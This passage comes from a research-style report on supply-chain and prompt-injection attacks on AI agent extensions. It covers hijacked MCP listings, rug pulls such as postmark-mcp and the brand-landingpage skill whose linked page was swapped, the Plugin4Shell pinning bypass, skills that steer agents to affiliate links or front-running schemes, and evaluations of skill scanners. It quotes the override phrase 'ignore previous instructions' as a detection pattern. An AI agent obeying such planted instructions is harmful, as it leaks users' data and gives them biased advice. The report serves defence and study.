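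These results apply only indirectly to installed extensions. The attacker was a script on a web page, and the tests used a substitute for Chrome's own version of WebMCP. But the agent is in a similar position if an attacker takes over an extension's listing, because the user installs the malicious version and the real one is absent.

### Taking over a listing

Li and Gao collected data on 67,057 MCP servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and searched it for takeover opportunities. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, store the servers' files themselves. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mostly link to code on GitHub, so trusting one of those links means trusting whoever currently controls the GitHub account.

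GitHub makes a deleted account's name available again after 90 days. If a registry still links to a server under that name, an attacker can register the name and recreate the project, so anyone who follows the link reaches the attacker's version. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 pointed to account names that no longer existed.

Renamed accounts create a similar risk. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but this stops if somebody claims the old name and recreates the project there. The researchers found 304 servers exposed to this risk. In 139 cases, the developer had also submitted the server under the new account, so users saw two listings and might choose the outdated one.

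Together, these cases make up about 1% of the listings in the four link-based registries. The researchers checked whether the account names were in use but didn't try to register any. Some names may still have been within the 90-day waiting period.

A third, rarer opening came from developers who had pasted their own GitHub access tokens into public configuration examples on mcp.so. Among 5,659 examples, Li and Gao found nine tokens, five of which still worked. An attacker could have used the working tokens to alter the developers' projects without waiting for a name to become free. A later check found only one token, which had expired.

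The study's most prominent figure, 833 vulnerable servers, is the number of servers in the four link-based registries whose code appeared to have an exploitable flaw, such as running text from the model as a program. It does not refer to takeovers. The researchers manually checked 41 of these servers and found four false alarms. The servers are not themselves malicious, but another extension could exploit them. For example, a poisoned description could get the model to send harmful text to a flawed tool that the user trusts.

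Only 18 servers had suspicious tool descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including one project that teaches people about insecure servers. In five cases, the developers had apparently just told the model to use another tool, without realising that a host might run a different tool with the same name. This is only weak evidence that attacks were rare, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and for labels meant to attract attention, both of which an attacker can leave out.

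### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have used name squatting to deceive people in both ClawHavoc and TrojanPony. The evidence that a copied tool, once installed, can get the model to select it over other tools comes from tests.

The TrojanPony attacker also took over legitimate projects with a stolen GitHub token. This resembles the leaked-token risk on mcp.so, although the reports don't identify the hijacked repositories as AI extensions. Li and Gao measured the opportunity to take over abandoned and renamed accounts but did not report any actual takeovers.

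Developers were already manipulating plugin selection in OpenAI's store in 2023, but the clearest example was a travel company competing for customers. ToolHijacker and the similar attacks described here are laboratory work.

The evidence for shadowing also comes mainly from demonstrations. The closest real case is the skill in Liu and colleagues' collection that added a hidden recipient to emails. That skill was meant to handle email, so it didn't clearly interfere with another extension. Some real cases may have gone unnoticed, because a log of the tools that ran would look normal.

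## Extensions that change after approval

An extension can pass a careful review and later turn harmful, which security researchers call a *rug pull*. The attack exploits the gap between when someone checks an extension and when the assistant uses it. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, calls these two points review time and runtime.

With a dormant trigger, the harmful code is already in the approved version, so a good enough reviewer could find it. In a rug pull, the harmful code may not be added until after approval, leaving reviewers nothing to find. The original author may be honest, because someone else can take over the extension and change it.

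A rug pull can happen in four ways. The publisher can release a harmful update, or someone else can gain control of the publisher's account or repository. The operator of a remote server can alter its tools. A skill can also send the agent to an outside page whose contents change later. The first two usually replace files on the user's computer, but the last two can leave every installed file unchanged.

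### The publisher releases a harmful update

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 an independent developer copied that server's code and published it in the npm package catalogue under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi, which discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

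The model could not detect the hidden recipient because the tool's code added it after the model called the tool to send an email, and the tool then reported success. The email skill in Liu and colleagues' study instead used written instructions to add a hidden recipient, so a cautious model could have refused to follow them.

The attack itself is well established. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The developer deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation, but this did not remove copies already installed.

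Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that the developer first published the package on September 15, two days before the harmful version. Fifteen good versions in two days would not have earned it much of a reputation. Koi, however, describes a tool that people had come to rely on before it turned malicious, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months. Anyone who first installed the package after September 17 probably got the harmful version straight away, so for them the attack was closer to name squatting than to a rug pull.

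The number of victims is much less certain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each, or 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day in total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. At 1,500 downloads a week, that fits a package that was online for little more than a week. But one person can download several versions, and automated systems download packages too, so the number of affected organisations could be far below 300.

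In August 2026, TechRadar reported a later campaign in which attackers cloned AI skills and afterwards added code that stole credentials. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, discovered the campaign. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. Some of these downloads may predate the harmful code, so the figure doesn't show how many people lost credentials.

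### An account or repository changes hands

In this case the publisher is also a victim, like the developer whose repositories the TrojanPony attacker altered. The largest claim about skills comes from AIR, the security company that reported the TrojanPony campaign. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* refers to earlier research in which 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Both figures are AIR's own. Li and Gao found similar weaknesses among MCP servers but did not study skills.

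### A remote server alters its tools

The operator of a remote MCP server can rewrite a tool description, or change what a tool does, without sending the user a new file. The host receives the new version the next time it connects. Unless the host has kept the old description, the user can't compare it with the new one.

The fact-of-the-day tool in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration is still the clearest example of an extension whose description changes after approval. No criminal case involving a remote server is as well documented. That is only somewhat reassuring, because an operator could show the harmful description for an hour and then restore the old one.

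### A skill refers to a page that someone replaces

AIR demonstrated the fourth kind of rug pull in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR presented the skill as a way for people without technical training to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a public collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

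The skill contained instructions for the agent to install a component by following the documentation at a web address AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the catalogue Skills.sh, found nothing wrong. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have read files or reached a company's internal systems.

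The skill's own files did not change, so rescanning them would have produced the same result, and pinning the skill to its reviewed version would not have helped. Anthropic's documentation warns about this danger in skills that fetch external pages.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted the agents by the email addresses they sent back. The Hacker News points out that nobody has confirmed the figure and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time.

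The Skills.sh listing *brand-landingpage* (2026) gives some outside evidence of how widely the skill spread. It shows 27,500 installs and a first appearance on May 2, but an install does not mean that an agent ran the script. If most of AIR's 26,000 agents came through that catalogue, nearly every install must have led to a run after the page changed, which seems high. People may also have installed the skill by other routes. The method is better supported than the number of agents, because Hoppe traced the submission, the review and the skill's file on GitHub.

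All the large figures for these cases come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Koi offers a gateway that blocks suspicious packages. AIR, which had raised $50 million by September 2026, sells a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

| Case | Cause | Company's figure | What it leaves open |
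|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Harmful update | Koi: about 300 organisations | How many downloads were by real users |
| Cloned skills | Harmful update | Zenity: 1.7 million downloads for one family | How many came after the skills turned harmful |
| Hijacked skills | Repository changes hands | AIR: 925 skills, 134,000 agents | How many agents ran altered code |
| brand-landingpage | Outside page replaced | AIR: about 26,000 agents | How many installs led to the script running |

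### Plugin4Shell

The usual protection against a harmful update is pinning, or fixing an extension to one reviewed version. Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins can pin a plugin with a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact state of the code. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so the agent should keep installing the reviewed code even if the repository's owner later publishes something else.

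On September 17, 2026, AIR reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini command-line agent) did not check whether the code they had loaded matched the hash. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

The flaw comes from an ambiguity in Git, the program the agents use to fetch plugin code. Git can find code by its hash or by the name of a branch, which is a line of development whose contents can change. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a branch's name can look exactly like a hash. If the repository's owner gives a branch the same name as the pinned hash, Git can fetch the branch instead. The agent then installs the branch's code and reports that it has installed the reviewed version.

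Google's agent had a related flaw. It downloaded the right code but then referred to it by a temporary label that could also be a branch name. The fix is the same for all four agents. After fetching the code, the agent should compute the hash of what it actually has and stop if this differs from the pinned hash.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on September 27:

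| Agent | Fixed version | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, dated June 16 | The release notes don't mention the fix, but AIR says Anthropic confirmed it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The list of changes mentions verifying plugin hashes |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching change found |
| Gemini command-line agent | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

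AIR had told all four companies in June. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of them and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Claude Code users could not have learned from the release notes that version 2.1.179 fixed a security problem. GitHub's documentation described pinned Copilot plugins as safe from later changes to a branch, a protection that Plugin4Shell defeats.

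AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the agent can install the substituted code without the user doing anything. But the attacker must first control the plugin's repository, either as a dishonest author or by taking it over. Plugin4Shell is therefore best seen as a way to bypass the main protection against the first two kinds of rug pull.

According to AIR's headline, the flaw affected millions of agents. This seems to count people who use the four products, and fewer people would have had a plugin that an attacker could swap. AIR says that a marketplace could block the version of the attack that uses a hash-like branch name by accepting plugins only from sites that forbid such names, which in practice means GitHub. So plugins on GitHub should not have been exposed to that version. Google's agent was the exception, because its mistake did not depend on a hash-like name.

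AIR also describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but in 2025 Li and Gao had already reported ways to take over listings in MCP registries.

### How often MCP servers change

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a census of the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next and looked for changes in the description, the software packages and the remote endpoints (the addresses where a host contacts the server).

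| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the changes measured | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change is *silent* if the meaning or destination changes but all the identifiers stay the same. Silent changes are usually less alarming than they sound. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as silent, and about nine in ten servers with a silent change had at least reworded their description. These descriptions are catalogue summaries of up to 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that an attacker would poison.

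None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, which list a server's tools, describe them to the model and specify what data they accept. The operator of a remote server could poison every tool without changing the server's registry entry. The census would probably not have counted an update like postmark-mcp 1.0.16 as a change either, because the package and its stated purpose could stay the same. So the census can't measure how many servers changed in these ways, which matter most.

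The 370 moved endpoints are the closest thing to rug pulls in the census. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious and thinks most were routine. It is also unclear how many existing users were switched to the new addresses, because that depends on whether their host looks up the address again or keeps using the saved one.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. This doesn't justify Kraishan's conclusion that a typical user's review was already out of date on the day of installation. The interval seems to start when the developer first publishes the server, and many early changes are probably corrections to a new listing. A user who installs the server months later may review a version that stays the same for a long time. The median also leaves out every server that never changed.

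### Why maintenance looks like an attack

Suppose a developer starts with a free hosting service and later moves the server to a company domain. The registry then shows the same server name with a new host. The entry would look the same if an attacker stole the developer's registry account and sent users to a hostile server. A reviewer can't tell the two apart without knowing who controls the new host and whether the original developer approved the move, and the registry entry contains neither fact.

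The other changes can also be legitimate. A developer may rewrite a description to correct a mistake or attract more users. A new permission may come with a new feature. Even a line of code that adds a hidden recipient can be legitimate in an email tool, if the user's company wants copies for its records. The line in postmark-mcp was an attack because it sent copies to the developer's own address without the users' agreement.

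An alarm for every change would therefore usually be false. If ten of the 370 moved endpoints had been attacks, which is only a guess for illustration, 97% of the alarms would still have been false. Such an alarm can prompt a reviewer to look again, but the reviewer still has to investigate each change.

### What the 2.96 odds ratio shows

Kraishan also ran a pattern-based scanner on the source code of 14,353 servers. Among the 6,699 with more than one version, the odds that the scanner reported a serious weakness were 2.96 times as high for servers with a silent change as for the others.

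Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so this does not quite mean three times as likely. If the scanner found a serious weakness in 6% of the stable servers, for example, the odds would be 6 to 94. Multiplying those odds by 2.96 is equivalent to a rate of about 16% for the servers with silent changes.

The ratio is good evidence that the two things tend to occur together, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.56 to 3.42. It isn't direct evidence about rug pulls, because the scanner mostly found careless code. The most common serious finding was a server that accepted network connections too freely, for instance without a login. Such a server is vulnerable but not malicious. When Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand, 12 were false alarms.

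The ratio also doesn't show that changing a description makes a server less safe, although Kraishan writes in the paper's conclusion that silent drift "triples the odds" of a serious finding. Kraishan favours the explanation that less careful developers both revise their listings more often and write weaker code. Size and age could also contribute, because larger projects give the scanner more code to search and older ones have had more time to change. Kraishan's separate model adjusts for size and age but doesn't include silent changes, so the 2.96 is unadjusted.

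The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. This fits the other evidence that such attacks are rare, but the scanner could recover tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, and it looked for the obvious wording of published attacks. It also read code on GitHub, which may differ from what a remote server is running.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

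The census compared versions but did not follow the registry from day to day. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed it for 89 days, from April 30 to July 28, 2026, using 120 saved copies. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time.

Only 11.9% of the entries changed in any way within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Among the servers Bharti observed most often, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

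Bharti's finding of 19% over 89 days is compatible with Kraishan's 51.1%, which covers only servers with more than one version. Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers make up 21% of the whole registry, which is close to Bharti's figure. The periods and the exact definition of a change differ, so the agreement is only rough.

Extrapolating from the daily rate greatly overestimates how many servers changed within a month, because many of the changes came from the same servers repeatedly. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If a different set of servers had changed each day, almost 36% would have changed within a month, three times the real figure.

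Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and rechecked the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed in the following period, and about 10% when servers that had arrived in the meantime were included. A server that had changed its description before was nearly five times as likely to change it as one that had not (13.8% against 2.8%), but only 5% of servers had any such history.

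Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its text changes and reviewing the whole catalogue at intervals. In the last month of the study, about 39 descriptions a day changed on a registry of nearly 19,000 servers. An automated check could easily handle that number, but it would cover only the catalogue's short summaries. Bharti did not observe the live tool descriptions, so the study does not show how often those change or how long a review of them stays valid.

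## Data collection and financial abuse without malware

An extension can harm its users while doing roughly what it advertises. For example, a recipe assistant may find good recipes but also send information about the user's health problems to an advertising company. Such an extension needs no malware or security flaw, because it misuses data or authority the user has already given it.

An infostealer, by contrast, takes files that the user never meant to share. The classes can overlap, as with the postmark-mcp server, which was a rug pull and also misused emails it had legitimately received. Many extensions in this class are not malicious in the sense used here, since a developer may ask for too much data out of carelessness.

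### Where ordinary business becomes abuse

The simplest case is an Action that requests data its task doesn't need. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) describes a custom GPT that created online résumés. Its Action requested the user's name, email address and a password of their choice. The server generated its own password for the résumé, so the user's choice served no purpose. Some users may have entered a password they also used for another account. The request was excessive whether the developer wanted to collect passwords or had just designed the form badly.

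Data collection for advertising is harder to classify as abuse. AI Tool Hunt, a custom GPT that recommended AI tools, contained an Action from the advertising service AdIntelli. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdIntelli received the GPT's name, its description and keywords from the conversation. The GPT didn't need to share any of this to recommend tools, but advertising pays for many free services, and users who know about it may accept it. It becomes abuse when users can't find out about it or refuse it, and ChatGPT didn't show users which Actions a GPT contained.

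A shopping skill that adds its author's affiliate code to links is harder still to judge. The shop uses the code to identify who sent the customer and pays that person a commission. Many product review sites earn money this way. If the skill picks the best product before adding the code, the buyer usually pays the same price and loses little, though the author should still mention the commission. If the skill picks products by commission, the buyer gets worse advice and believes it is neutral.

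### What GPT Actions collected in 2024

Wu's team, which included the lead researcher of the 2023 plugin study, collected about 119,000 custom GPTs in May 2024. The study focused on the 4.6% that used Actions. Each Action must include a plain-language description of the data it requests. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort these descriptions into 145 types, and it was right for about 92% of a sample they checked by hand.

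Half of the 4,592 Actions requested at least five items of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. These figures count the data requested, not the data users sent. About 83% of the Actions belonged to someone other than the GPT's developer, judging by their web domains. These third-party Actions requested 6% more items on average.

The more important difference is that one third-party Action can appear in many GPTs. AdIntelli was in about 190 GPTs, or 3.5% of those that used Actions. Wu and colleagues point out that a company in that position could combine what the same person says to several GPTs, but they did not observe this. None of the three items AdIntelli asked for identifies a person, so it would have needed another way to recognise a returning user.

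An Action can also receive data that the user meant for another, because all the Actions in a GPT share one context. In Healthy Chef, a custom GPT that suggested recipes and diet plans, the recipe service received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising Action called Adzedek received the whole request, including health details. Of the GPTs with Actions, about 5% connected to more than one outside domain, which made this kind of exposure possible.

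OpenAI already prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and access keys, but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions asked for some kind of credential. Most of these asked for API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. Only 0.7% of the GPTs with Actions asked for passwords. One of them, Cax TaskPal, told users it needed their user name and password for OAuth, a login method designed mainly so that users don't have to hand over their password.

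Some of the excess data collection was probably accidental. Nearly 2% of the GPTs with Actions included one called OpenAI Profile, which could retrieve a user's phone number and email address. It had been an example in OpenAI's GPT builder, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many developers included it without meaning to.

The paper's abstract also reports that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. That figure is rough. It appears to include Actions whose privacy policies covered the data only in vague terms, so the share with clear policies would be lower. It may also wrongly exclude some Actions, because about 13% of the mismatches that the researchers' software reported were false alarms, and a single false alarm was enough to exclude an Action. Many policies were useless, however. Among Actions whose policy text appeared at least four times in the collection, 27%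 had an empty policy, and another 3.8% linked to a tracking pixel, an invisible image that records who views it.

Wei and Xue tested 10,000 custom GPTs, both popular and little-used, between July and October 2024. Of the 1,568 that offered outside services, 738 (47%) collected users' questions or other parts of the conversation. This is close to Wu's finding that 46.5% of the GPTs with Actions collected search queries. Some of this collection is to be expected, since a search service can't work without a query.

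The researchers also looked for GPTs that collected data they did not need. They used a language model to examine 1,293 GPTs. It flagged 18, and the researchers confirmed eight (0.6% of the total) by triggering the services themselves. Six of the eight collected email addresses, three of them through an optional field. At least one of the eight is debatable, because it wrote LinkedIn connection requests and asked for the user's company, which seems useful in such a message. But the true rate could also be higher than 0.6%, because the model was small and the researchers don't report checking the GPTs it cleared.

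The main problem in 2024 therefore seems to have been broad data fields, such as the user's whole question, which could contain almost any kind of personal information. Requests for obviously irrelevant data were much rarer.

### What ChatGPT's present rules require

These findings describe a product that OpenAI is retiring. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the current ChatGPT directory and address most of the practices the two studies found.

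| Practice in 2024 | Present rule |
|---|---|
| Collecting broad parts of the conversation | Tools may ask only for what the task needs, and may not request the full history or raw transcripts |
| Serving advertisements | Prohibited |
| Tracking users | Allowed only if disclosed, narrow in scope and under meaningful user control |
| Asking for passwords or access keys | Prohibited, as are payment card data, protected health information and government identity numbers |
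| Empty or irrelevant privacy policies | The policy must state what the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long they keep it |

The ban on advertisements is a change of direction for OpenAI, which had earlier dropped its restrictions on ads in custom GPTs. The current guidelines also prohibit plugins from transferring money or cryptocurrency and from making investment trades.

Developers don't always follow the rules, as the passwords in the 2024 data show. Both studies predate the current directory, so their percentages can't be applied to today's plugins.

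### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

On ClawHub, skill authors have abused agents' access to money as well as data. The ClawHavoc campaign led the registry to add two screening systems, VirusTotal and ClawScan. Unit 42 then studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

| Skill | What it offered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
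| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | Help for users of the trading site TradingView | Led to an infostealer |
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | The same | Led to the same infostealer |
| omnicogg | Connections to services such as Reddit and Spotify | Delivered the infostealer AMOS |
| money-radar | Comparisons of banks, brokers and exchanges | Sent users through its publisher's affiliate links |
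| letssendit | Joint launch of a cryptocurrency token | Pooled agents' money so that its operator could buy first |

Three of the five delivered ordinary malware. The TradingView skills, published on May 17, used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and a different infostealer. ClawHub's checks passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other. The omnicogg skill carried its malware in an unusually large file, and many scanners skip files that large. Another security company, JFrog, had reported omnicogg in March, but the skill was still available in mid-May.

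Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five it reported don't show how common such skills are. After the report, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts involved.

### Affiliate links and front-running

The money-radar skill gave financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever someone used it, the agent first had to download a product list from a website the publisher controlled. The list held about 60 products, each with a referral link, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the products at any time without modifying the installed skill, as AIR did with the web page behind brand-landingpage.

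Ordinary affiliate fraud usually interferes with a purchase the customer has already chosen. eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Ad Blocker Caught Hijacking Amazon Affiliate Links* describes a browser extension that hid sponsored products and secretly targeted the Amazon links on the page. The main loser is normally another affiliate, such as a blogger who had earned the commission. With money-radar, the agent itself made the recommendation. A user could end up with a costlier account or a worse exchange because the publisher earned more from it, and better providers not on the list could lose a customer.

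Unit 42 does not identify anyone who lost money this way, and a comparison service that openly takes commissions can be legitimate. Unit 42's case against money-radar is based on its hidden purpose and on the website, which had previously appeared in campaigns that trick people into pasting harmful commands.

The letssendit scheme used *front-running*, which means buying before purchases you know others will make. Agents that had installed the skill sent cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token called SENDIT at its lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token would then go on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.

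Buying first matters because the token followed a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Suppose the first 100 tokens cost $1 each, the next 100 cost $2, and so on:

1. The operator buys the first 100 tokens for $100.
2. The agents' money buys the next 200 for $500.
3. Outside buyers pay $400 for another 100.
4. The operator sells at $4 each and receives $400, a profit of $300.

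The agents' owners and the outside buyers have paid $900 for tokens that they can sell for only $600 in total. Their combined loss of $300 equals the operator's profit. If the agents sell next, their owners recover their $500 and the outside buyers lose $300. If the outside buyers sell first, they lose $100 and the agents' owners lose $200.

Unit 42 mainly describes the loss to outside buyers, but the example shows that the agents' owners are at risk too. They also depend on the operator to hand over the tokens. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents joined or how much money the operator took, and it describes parts of the scheme only as possibilities. The report is good evidence of how the skill was meant to work, but not of the damage.

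### Browser extensions that copy chatbot conversations

Browser extensions can access people's conversations with AI assistants even though they extend the browser rather than the assistant. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with more than six million Chrome users, was copying people's chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. Google had given it a "Featured" badge, which it is supposed to award only after a review.

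When a user opened a chatbot's website, the Urban VPN extension added a script to the page. Messages between the page and the chatbot company passed through this script, which copied the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies and sent them to Urban VPN's servers. This happened even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

The publisher had added the code that copied chats in a July 9, 2025 update that browsers installed automatically. Koi Security found the same code in three of the publisher's other products and counted just over eight million users across the Chrome and Edge stores. The company probably collected chats from fewer people than that, because some users would not have opened a chatbot in that browser.

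The publisher's documents support the main finding. In its privacy policy, the publisher said that it collected AI prompts and replies and disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The policy also named BiScience, a data broker, as a recipient of browsing data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that BiScience owns the publisher. The consent screen also mentioned AI chats, but presented the collection as a way to protect users. Users who installed the extension before July never saw that version.

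Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes such collection as "technically disclosed" but far outside what users expect. By December 18, the publisher's extensions had apparently disappeared from Chrome's store, but the Edge versions were still available.

*900K Users Hit as Malicious Chrome Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Chats* (Underhill, 2026) describes extensions that asked permission to collect anonymous analytics and then took entire conversations. Microsoft later detected activity from fake AI-assistant extensions in more than 20,000 organisations. Microsoft also reports about 900,000 installs and names ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so this is probably the same campaign and the totals shouldn't be added together.

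Expel's *On the radar* reports that the security company handled several dozen incidents in a single month. In July, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported that Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, which had about 100,000 users, was copying chats from nine AI services. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related Chrome extensions have 115 million users in total, though nobody has accused most of these extensions of spying.

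Well-known companies also collect chats. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Secure Annex found chat collection in extensions from the web-analytics firms Similarweb and Sensor Tower, with 1 million and 600,000 users respectively. Similarweb introduced the monitoring in May 2025 but did not add a full pop-up with terms that made the collection explicit until January 2026. The pop-up makes the practice more honest, though many people accept such terms without reading them.

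### Consent when the model chooses the data

Urban VPN's software copied everything, so a clear notice could have described exactly what users were giving up. With an Action or a plugin, the user agrees to a connection before anyone knows what data it will carry, because the model selects the data later, when it fills in the fields of a request from the conversation.

Custom GPTs needed users' permission to contact an outside service, but Wei and Xue note that users usually didn't know why the GPT was contacting it or what data it would send. When OpenAI opened its app directory to outside developers, it promised to show users which types of data an app might receive, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Now Allows Developers to Propose Apps to ChatGPT*. Disclosing the type of data helps, but it reveals little about the content. For example, someone who agrees to share search queries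 with a recipe service may not expect a query to mention their diabetes.

The host could ask the user to approve the exact text of every request. But the approval screen may hide part of that text, as Cursor's did in the WhatsApp demonstration, and users who see many approval screens may stop reading them.

Narrow fields are more dependable because they limit what the model can put in them. A field for a list of ingredients is unlikely to carry a user's medical history, whatever the user agreed to. OpenAI now requires developers to design their tools with narrow fields. Wei and Xue cite a similar principle in European data protection law, that an organisation may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. This duty still applies when a user clicks "agree".

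Narrow data fields would not have helped the users of money-radar, because the harm was biased advice rather than the loss of private data. They could have consented to this only if they had been told about the commission along with the recommendation. But they heard only from the agent, and the person earning the commission had written its instructions.

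## Scanning extensions before they are listed

Users see little of what an extension will do, so some catalogues try to find harmful ones before listing them. In laboratory tests, the best scanners now catch nearly every malicious skill, but they also flag so many harmless ones that a catalogue couldn't block everything they flag. Scanners that rarely raise false alarms mostly catch known malware and miss other attacks. Nearly all these tests, like the counts of malicious extensions, cover only skills.

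### Four ways to examine a skill

A *signature* identifies something analysts have already found to be malicious, such as a particular file. Signature scanning can miss a skill that leads to malware but contains almost no code itself. One such skill, called Yahoo Finance, came from hightower6eu, the busiest ClawHavoc account. VirusTotal, which runs each submission through many antivirus engines, found that none flagged the skill, but 16 recognised the Mac malware it led to.

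*Static rules* search a skill's code and text for risky patterns without running anything. This takes a fraction of a second, but the search doesn't show whether the skill's task justifies a risky step. Rules also depend on particular wording. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's scanner in rules-only mode on 165 skills with planted instructions. It flagged one, because the text contained the phrase "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS".

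A *language model* can read the code and instructions together and assess whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini, detected that the Yahoo Finance skill required users to run a program from an untrusted source. A model can also connect evidence from several files. Wang and colleagues describe a troubleshooting skill in which the instructions ask for a diagnostic report, the settings add the user's cloud access keys to it, and a script uploads the result. Each step looks fairly ordinary alone. However, the model reads text written by the attacker, which may mislead it.

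A *sandbox*, like the one in Liu and colleagues' study, gives direct evidence of what a skill does, whatever its description says. It can miss malicious behaviour if the trigger doesn't occur during the test. A skill also does nothing until an agent uses it for a task. If that agent refuses a malicious instruction, the sandbox may record nothing harmful, even though a less careful agent would have obeyed.

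### MalSkillBench's tests

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners designed for or adapted to skills, some of them in two modes, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The team generated 3,214 of the malicious skills and checked them in a sandbox. The rest were the 703 real samples from ClawHub and 27 from scanners' own test files. The harmless skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

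The table shows eight of the twelve results. The share of malicious skills that a scanner catches is its *recall*.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
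| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 548 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |

Adding a language model to Sentry's rules raised recall from 28.7% to 98.4%, but false alarms also rose, from 548 to 937. Legitimate skills also install helper programs, run commands and request access tokens, so a model that looks for unjustified requests will sometimes flag a justified one.

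In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of the prompt-injection skills and 99.8% of the skills that carried their attack in code. Its recall was above 91% for every type of harmful behaviour. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection and attacks on the agent.

The other model-based scanners had lower recall on prompt injection than on code attacks. AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 99.2% to 74.8%, and Cisco's from 96.5% to 83.1%. Each caught only about a third of the skills meant to distort the agent's answers. Legitimate skills also contain instructions for how an agent should answer, so the scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the user's task.

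The prompt-injection results may overstate how well scanners that use a model perform. Guo's team counted refusals as passes when it checked the skills it had generated, so its collection may contain more injections that a model can recognise than a collection made by an attacker would.

### Why VirusTotal did better on real samples

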